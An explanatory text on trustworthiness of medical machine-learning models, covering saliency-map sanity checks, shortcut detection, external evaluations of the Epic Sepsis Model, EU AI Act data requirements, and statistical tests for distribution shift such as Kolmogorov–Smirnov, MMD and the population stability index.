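A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to change for the model to give the opposite answer. DeGrave and colleagues produced such images with CycleGAN, a method that trains two generators together. Generator G alters COVID-negative images to look like COVID-positive ones, and generator F does the reverse. Two other networks are trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, while the generators are trained to produce images that those networks classify as real.

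A generator could fool them by producing a picture of a completely different patient, which would explain nothing. The training therefore also penalises the generators if an image does not return to its original form after passing through both:

cycle error = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is an image without COVID-19 and y is an image with it. The penalty encourages the generators to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what separates the two groups. A researcher can then compare each image with its altered version to find the differences.

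Generator G made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. But the generators also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The researchers' COVID-19 models reliably gave the opposite answer on the altered images.

A saliency map can highlight the lungs without showing which of their features matters, whereas a counterfactual image shows that they became cloudier. However, the generators that produce counterfactual images learn how the two groups of images differ, which may include differences the COVID-19 model does not use. They also change several features at once, so if the model's answer flips, it is unclear whether the change to the lungs or the marker caused it. Changing one feature at a time, as in the marker swap, can show which was responsible.

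### How far to trust a saliency map

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it had nothing general to learn. A map that explains what the model has learned should change substantially in both tests.

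When the model's parameters were random, maps made from simple gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the model's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the pixel scores became scrambled, but the outline of the object remained visible, so a person could easily think the map was still valid.

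Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. This is a particular problem for X-rays, because a metal marker has sharp edges and might stand out on a map even if the model doesn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, an extension of Integrated Gradients, so their marker swap was an important check.

Researchers still disagree about how much the tests prove. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later argument that the results depend on the choice of images. Guided Backpropagation passed a revised test that used images with several objects.

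### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that their models had learned shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also help someone with no such suspicion. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as defective if adding the tag to other children's images made it classify more than 85% of them as pre-pubertal, and as normal if the figure was below 10%.

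The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The defective model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the saliency method. The normal model did not rely on the tag, but its maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag could therefore easily reject a sound model.

When the images had no tag, the maps did not clearly show that the model was defective. This is a hard version of the test, since an engineer with images from the training hospital would normally see some tags. However, some shortcuts are hard to detect even when they are present. The methods did not reliably reveal a blurred background, for example, even though the researchers knew it was there.

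They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who were not warned about shortcuts gave a defective classifier a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them less confident, but not enough to reject it. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it is useful only to someone who already knows what to test.

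*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective.

### Letting a program propose the suspects

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find candidate concepts that nobody has thought to test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features. It has thousands of features but uses only a few for each image, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing.

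Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. A language model wrote a description of each of the 100 most coherent features from each image model. In a separate run, the language model picked the right description from five options for 83 features from one image model and 70 from the other, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

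Ten features kept up to 87.8% of the original AUC in tasks such as recognising anatomy. In the best case, the AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the ten features kept about 73% of the advantage over guessing. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the images showed no disease, so the experiment could not show whether the method finds shortcuts in diagnosis.

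Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the answer perfectly. They tested the classifier on all four combinations of lung and drain. On the combination where it did worst, it was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

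The researchers next trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to score how likely each feature was to be a cue that was not itself evidence of the disease. Thirty-eight features scored at least 8 out of 10, including ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When the researchers retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on such features, several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data.

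Each combination had only 25 test patients, so a score of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The repair also required more knowledge than the search for features. To separate the effect of a drain from the effect of a collapsed lung, the researchers used 600 images balanced using drain labels, and they also used labelled images to choose their settings. A developer who had never thought of drains would not have those labels.

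Older repair methods have a similar limitation. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. The model did better at outside hospitals, but its developers had to know that beam direction was a problem. According to DeGrave and colleagues, training a model to ignore the source of its images also fails when one source supplies all the sick patients, because the model would have to ignore the disease as well. The developer then needs new images that break the link between source and disease, such as X-rays of healthy patients from the hospital that supplied the sick ones.

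## A sepsis alarm used across many hospitals, and the case for local models

Few of the COVID-19 detectors reached patients, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when independent researchers first tested it closely. Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging response to an infection. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. Early treatment saves lives, but in the first hours doctors often can't tell sepsis from other conditions.

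### How the alarm works

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the first version of its sepsis model, developed on records from three health systems. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that these records covered 405,000 patient visits or stays.

Version 1 is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The items include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

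The weights were the same in every hospital. One predictor was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis.

### The test at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. The AUC, the ranking measure also used for the pneumonia detectors, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

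With the alarm set at a score of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alarms were right, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alarm would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had responded every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

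Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 cases themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 alarms.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the 1,709 already missed. It could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold chosen. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alarm with a poor AUC could still save lives if it makes staff check on patients more often, though the association alone does not show that the alarm caused the reduction.

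### Definition, timing and shift

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 can't be attributed only to moving the model to a new hospital. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

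Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much a model's measured performance can depend on how sepsis is defined. They ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and scored the same predictions against three common definitions. The AUC was 0.85 under one, 0.89 under another and 0.94 under the third.

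The timing of predictions matters even more. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. The model's score jumps at 9:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:00. In a test that includes every prediction made before 10:00, the jump counts as a warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

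In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. They kept the model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
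| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The highest figure is better than Epic's own, at a hospital where Epic had not trained the model. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing. Timing can therefore change the AUC by 0.40 without any distribution shift, which is at least twice the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. This means we can't attribute the whole gap to shift, though it doesn't show how much of Epic's figure came from leakage.

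Part of the drop may come from the researchers' decision to give each stay its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while patients without it typically stayed 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score by accident. Predictions made early in a stay are also based on less data. But an alarm is only useful if it works early. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments, version 1 caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

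Separate evidence points to real differences between hospitals. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Higher rates of sepsis can't explain this on their own, because label shift alone would leave the AUC unchanged. The patients or their records must also have differed in other ways. Chemotherapy, for example, can lower a patient's white cell count, which in someone else might be a sign of sepsis.

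The best estimate of the size of these differences comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, even though they used the same definition of sepsis and the same timing rule at each. Some of that spread may come from unfamiliar patients and some from patients who are harder to diagnose, the two causes that Koh and colleagues separated for wildlife cameras. Comparing the hospitals' data would not separate these causes because, as *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out, we can't determine from the distributions of predictors and outcomes whether the patients differ or only the way staff measure them.

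### A second version, trained locally

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with a large collection of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Version 2 also let each health system train the model further on its own records. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

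Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the same four systems, after each system had trained it on local records. For a fair comparison, they set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alarms that were right | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
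| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every system. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90. Among these predictions, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors acted.

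Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

False alarms are also still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, shows how easily a headline figure can hide this. In that study, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. By the second method, there were about 24 false alarms for every true one.

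The improvement may not be due to local training. Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its methods. All four health systems trained the model locally, so nobody knows how well it would have done without local training. A health system could find out by silently running a version without local training alongside its own, as these four did with version 1.

The thresholds are better evidence that hospitals differ. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60%. Accuracy still differed between hospitals after local training. The AUCs ranged over 0.10, compared with 0.19 for version 1, which suggests that sepsis is harder to predict in some hospitals' patients. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict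 than sepsis already present on arrival, and the two university hospitals with the lowest AUCs had more cases that began in hospital.

### The argument for a model that fits one hospital

Joseph Futoma and colleagues argued in *The Myth of Generalisability in Clinical Research and Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) that researchers who insist on models that work everywhere may overlook ones that would be useful in a particular hospital. On this view, a model built for one hospital is not a failure just because it performs badly in another.

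The case for local models is strongest where the same entry in a record means different things in different hospitals. Suppose hospital A measures lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis, in every patient with a fever, and 5% of the patients it tests have sepsis. Hospital B orders the test only when a doctor is already worried, and 40% of the patients it tests have sepsis. If a developer pools equal numbers of tests from both, a model whose only input is that a test was ordered will learn a risk of 22.5%, which is far too high for A and far too low for B. More data from the same two hospitals would not help, but training a separate model for each one would.

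The developer could also give a shared model each patient's hospital as an input. For a model used only in hospitals A and B, this is legitimate information about what a lactate test means, even though recognising the hospital was a fault in the pneumonia detectors.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of predictions in intensive care, gives the argument some support. It found that simple models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study warned that models that succeed in one setting or period may not suit another, and that health systems need data scientists who can test them.

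There are too few published tests for hospitals to rely on. Researchers at Northwell Health searched for outside tests of three of Epic's prediction tools, including the sepsis model, and found 22 studies covering 34 sites, TechTarget reported. Version 2 of the sepsis model alone runs in more than 700 hospitals.

But a poor result in another hospital can still be informative. If A's model fails at B because it relies on A's testing habits, it will also fail at A when those habits change. Some general models do work well across hospitals. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, notes that a model called Sepsis Watch performed strongly across different health systems, though it describes such results as uncommon. The intensive care study found that simpler models also held up better when moved between hospitals, so a hospital may not always have to give up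 local fit to get a model that works elsewhere.

### Hospitals too small to train their own

Mass General Brigham trained its version of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters. If 2.9% of them involved sepsis, the same rate as in the later test, the training data included roughly 7,250 cases. The system's two smallest hospitals, which serve rural areas, recorded 102 cases between them in the five and a half months of the test. At that rate, one of them would need about 65 years to collect 7,250 cases.

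A small hospital would struggle even to check a model that someone else trained. If it tested an alarm on 51 cases, its share of the 102, and the alarm caught 60% of them, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

Sharing a model within a network solves much of this problem. The Mass General Brigham model had an AUC of 0.89 at the two small hospitals, the same as across the whole system. "Local" here meant nine hospitals that belong to one organisation and use the same record system, but differ greatly in size and patients. A small hospital outside any network doesn't have this option, and might do better with a general model and a threshold adjusted to its own patients.

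### Local records can contain local mistakes

A hospital's records show what its doctors recognised and treated. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a laboratory culture and gave antibiotics. They note that their study therefore leaves out untreated cases.

This becomes an injustice if doctors miss sepsis more often in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose 100 patients who speak English and 100 who need an interpreter develop sepsis, and doctors recognise it in 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. The other 40 patients who need an interpreter enter the training data as people without sepsis. A locally trained model learns to give similar patients lower scores. When the hospital tests the model on its own records, failing to raise an alarm for one of these missed cases counts as a correct decision.

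A general model might catch some of the 40 if other hospitals treat such patients better, but those catches would count as false alarms in the local test. Wong and colleagues looked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found only those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. Their audit is reassuring about the cases that doctors treated, but it could not detect a group whose sepsis doctors tended to miss. Detecting such a group would require someone to review the records of patients who were never diagnosed with sepsis, or follow up those who later died or returned to hospital.

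### When doctors change what they do

A local model can also become less accurate when the hospital changes a routine, even if it admits the same kinds of patients. If hospital B adopts A's policy and starts measuring lactate in everyone with a fever, an order for the test will no longer mean that a doctor is worried. Because of this concept shift, a model trained on B's old records will overestimate the risk for many patients.

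The alarm may change how clinicians treat patients. A nurse who sees a high score may send a culture and start antibiotics, and the patient may meet the definition of sepsis partly because the alarm went off. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after version 2 replaced version 1. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained their model on records from early 2023 and found no drift between March and August 2024, though a few months is a short time to look for drift.

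General models face changes in practice too, but local models require each organisation to do its own continuous monitoring and retraining. The 95 organisations using version 2 could be running 95 different models under the same name, so a fault that one hospital discovers may not exist in the next.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates this choice for systems it classes as high-risk, which would probably include a sepsis alarm sold as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 10*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the two paragraphs most relevant here.

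Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires.

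Under these paragraphs, a developer who intends a model for one hospital in Lisbon needs data suited to that hospital's patients, not data that represent everybody. Records from three health systems would be much harder to defend if the developer intended the model for every hospital in the EU. Article 10(3) also lets a developer meet its requirements with a combination of datasets, so a small hospital could add its own records to a larger shared collection.

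Article 42 makes the local option easier by presuming that a system meets the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if its developer has trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. The European Commission's *Article 42* shows no change to this provision in 2026 either. Without the presumption, the developer of a general model can still comply, but would have to show in some other way that its data take each setting into account.

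It is less clear how the presumption applies to a model like version 2, which is trained first on data from elsewhere and then on local records. Article 42 does not specify how much of the training data must come from the intended setting, but it does require testing on data from that setting. A hospital that adjusted a model locally but relied on the vendor's test results therefore could not claim the presumption.

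The presumption covers only the setting and does not extend to Article 10(3), so the Lisbon developer must still show that the data represent the groups of patients the hospital treats. Article 10(2) separately requires developers to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as a sepsis alarm does when it prompts a doctor to order a test. A developer whose records label untreated patients as healthy could therefore benefit from Article 42 and still breach Article 10.

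## A comparison of statistical tests for shift

A hospital can measure the accuracy of a sepsis alarm only once it knows which patients had sepsis. It has the inputs much sooner, so it can check for distribution shift by comparing old inputs with new ones. A two-sample test makes this comparison by calculating the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The test flags a shift if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%.

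Good tests for shift in a single number, such as a patient's temperature, have existed for decades. It is less obvious how to compare two sets of images, because each image consists of thousands of numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the main options on image data. Most of these first reduce each image to a few numbers, called features, and then test the features one at a time or all together.

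### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single feature, such as the brightness of an image. For every possible brightness z, it calculates the share of old images at or below z and the share of new images at or below z. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = largest value of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With n old images and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). For 200 images on each side, the threshold is 0.136. If 50% of the old images and 66% of the new ones are darker than a certain level, the gap of 0.16 exceeds the threshold and the test raises an alarm.

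If the developer tests 20 independent features this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of features and testing each one at 0.25%. The multiplier rises from 1.36 to 1.83 and the threshold from 0.136 to 0.183. The brightness gap of 0.16 then no longer causes an alarm, even if the change is real. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because it works however the features are related, although it is stricter than necessary when they are correlated.

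| Images on each side | Threshold for one feature | Threshold corrected for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.183 |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

Whether the test raises an alarm depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With 20,000 images on each side, it raises an alarm for a change from 50% to 52%, even after the correction, though such a small change would rarely affect a model. With 200 images on each side, it misses a change eight times as large.

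Testing features separately also misses changes in how they are related. Suppose a wildlife camera once recorded large animals by day and small ones at night, and now records the reverse. If half of the images are still bright and half still show large animals, the distribution of each feature is unchanged, so the separate tests don't detect the shift.

### Comparing all the features together

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole images by their similarity. Rabanser and colleagues measured the similarity of two images a and b with this function:

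k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

It equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the researchers set it to the median distance between the images. The statistic is then:

MMD² = average k(old, other old) + average k(new, other new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old image is on average as similar to a new image as to another old one, and the terms roughly cancel. If the new images have moved away from the old ones, the average similarity between old and new images falls and MMD² rises.

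Suppose that two old images have brightness 0 and 1, and two new ones have brightness 2 and 3. The median distance is 1.5. The similarity is 0.51 between the two images in each set, and averages 0.16 between an old image and a new one. MMD² is therefore 0.51 + 0.51 − 0.33, or about 0.70.

To test whether 0.70 is unusually high, the developer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as high as the real one. Four images can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, which give 0.70, −0.07 and −0.63. The real division gives the highest result, so the p-value is one third. This is the lowest p-value possible with three divisions, so four images are too few for an alarm at the 5% level.

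MMD would detect the change at the wildlife camera if it had enough images. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of images because MMD compares them in pairs. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues did not run it on more than 1,000 new images.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A developer can also train a second model to distinguish old images from new ones. If this model does better than guessing on images it was not trained on, the two sets must differ.

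With 200 images on each side, the developer trains the classifier on 100 old and 100 new images and tests it on the other 200. If there is no shift, the classifier should get about 100 right. An alarm at the 5% level requires at least 115 correct, an accuracy of 57.5%. With 20,000 images on each side, an accuracy of about 50.7% is enough, so this test also detects very small changes when data is plentiful. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that calculates the p-value by shuffling the labels, as in the MMD test.

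The method is weak with small samples because half of the data goes into training the classifier. But the developer can look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new, which often show what has changed.

### Which combination detected most shifts

Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An MNIST image has 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. They simulated ten kinds of shift:

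- random noise at three strengths
- rotating, moving and zooming images at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to fool a classifier
- removing some of the images of one class
- two combinations of altered images and missing classes

For most shifts, they tested versions affecting 10%, 50% and 100% of the images. They repeated each trial on five random splits of the data and used between 10 and 10,000 new images. The table shows how often the main combinations detected a shift.

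| Features | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Class probabilities from an image classifier | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
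| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Class probabilities from an image classifier | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Old-or-new classifier | Accuracy against chance | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Principal components are the combinations of pixels that vary most between images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. An untrained autoencoder compresses images more or less at random, yet it gave the best results with MMD.

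The best combination overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave to each of the ten classes. This is convenient because a deployed classifier already produces these probabilities. The correction for running ten tests is also much milder than the correction for testing thousands of pixels, which probably helped. Earlier theory justified the method only for label shift, but the method also worked well for most of the other shifts.

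The method cannot detect a shift that leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a wildlife model was trained without any images of boar and labels every boar as a deer, with the same confidence it assigns to real deer. If boar replaced all the deer at a site, the probabilities would stay the same and the test would not detect the change.

Detection also depended heavily on the kind of shift. With 1,000 new images, the best combination detected the medium rotations and zooms in 90% of trials and the adversarial changes in 83%. It detected missing images of one class in only 40%, medium noise in 23% and weak noise in 10%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

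The share of affected images also mattered. With 100 new images, the best combination raised an alarm in 64% of trials when every image had changed, but in only 25% when 10% of the images had changed. When few images are affected, Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for unusual individual images instead.

They also tested MNIST with its original split, expecting no shift between the training and test images, which many researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The tests detected a shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion. The shift did not appear to harm the classifier, so this result shows how easily a test can detect a real difference of no practical importance.

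None of these tests can detect pure concept shift, because they use only the inputs, which stay the same.

### Measuring the size of a shift

A p-value depends on both the size of a shift and the number of images, so developers who want to measure the size use a distance between the two distributions instead.

Banks often use the population stability index to check whether loan applicants have changed. The analyst divides the cases into groups and compares the old share q of each group with its new share p:

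PSI = sum over groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose that the images for a target detector change from 90% desert and 10% forest to 20% desert and 80% forest. Desert adds (0.2 − 0.9) × ln(0.2 / 0.9), or 1.05, to the index, and forest adds (0.8 − 0.1) × ln(0.8 / 0.1), or 1.46, for a total of about 2.5.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The value for the change from desert to forest is ten times the upper limit. These limits are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, sets the upper limit at 0.2.

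Fixed limits also don't adjust for sample size. The 2023 review cites work showing that, when nothing has changed, the index follows a known distribution after rescaling. Under that distribution, with ten groups, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time with 200 cases on each side, but almost never with 20,000.

Small groups can also distort the index. A group that grows from 0.1% to 3% of cases adds 0.10 to the index by itself, and a group that is missing from one of the datasets makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the index with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). This limit keeps the measure stable but makes it less sensitive to large shifts.

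The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which the old values would have to move to match the new ones. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two curves that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares. If every old image has a brightness of 100 and every new one has 101, the Wasserstein distance is 1. If every new image has a brightness of 200 instead, the distance is 100. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 1 in both cases because the old and new values don't overlap. To apply the Wasserstein distance to terrain categories such as desert and forest, the analyst would first have to assign a distance between them.

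### Why a distance does not give the loss of accuracy

If the detector's accuracy on each terrain stays the same, the change in its overall accuracy is:

change = sum over terrains of (new share − old share) × accuracy on that terrain

The population stability index uses the shares but not the accuracies. The detector that was right on 95% of desert images and 60% of forest images loses 24.5 percentage points of accuracy in the move from desert to forest. A detector that is right on 80% of both would lose none, although the index is 2.5 for both detectors. The index is also the same in both directions, so it would still be 2.5 if the army moved back to the desert and the first detector gained 24.5 points.

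The share of images from each terrain can at best set an upper limit on the loss in accuracy. Here 70% of the images have moved from one terrain to the other, so accuracy can change by at most 70 points, which is too wide a range to be much use.

The same problem occurs with real data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained several models on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. One model's accuracy fell by 13.8 points and another's by 7.4, so a single distance between the two collections could not have predicted both losses.

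A large distance between old and new data can also accompany a small loss of accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests models for tabular data. On four of its datasets, MMD and four other detectors clearly distinguished old data from new, even though accuracy had fallen by less than 4.84 points, the threshold for counting the shift as harmful. Determining whether a shift is harmful requires a different kind of test.

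### What later evaluations confirmed

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the combinations from *Failing Loudly*: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on raw pixels, the same test on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. Its detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, so those results seem reliable. It did not repeat the test on class probabilities, which had performed best.

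Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing features separately worked about as well as testing them together. Pullu and colleagues found important exceptions. With 1,000 images, MMD, which tests features together, detected missing classes in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected them in at most 27% and 13%. Pullu and colleagues also used five families of artificial data in which only the relation between the inputs and the label changed. When they included the label as a feature, MMD detected the change in all five families, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on separate features missed it in two.

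Their largest experiment used 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, with artificial changes added to an artificial label. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm for every block of data, changed or not. The researchers blame columns that behave like identification numbers, combined with sampling from the start of each block instead of at random, more than the large sample size. Values in these ID-like columns differ between samples even when customers behave as before.

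A faster, approximate version of MMD did much better. When the researchers made strong changes, it detected them in 80.4% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the others. The true false-alarm rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers used some of the same blocks to set the threshold. The detection rate averaged over strong and weak changes was 40.2%, which implies that the test detected none of the weak ones. Those changes altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

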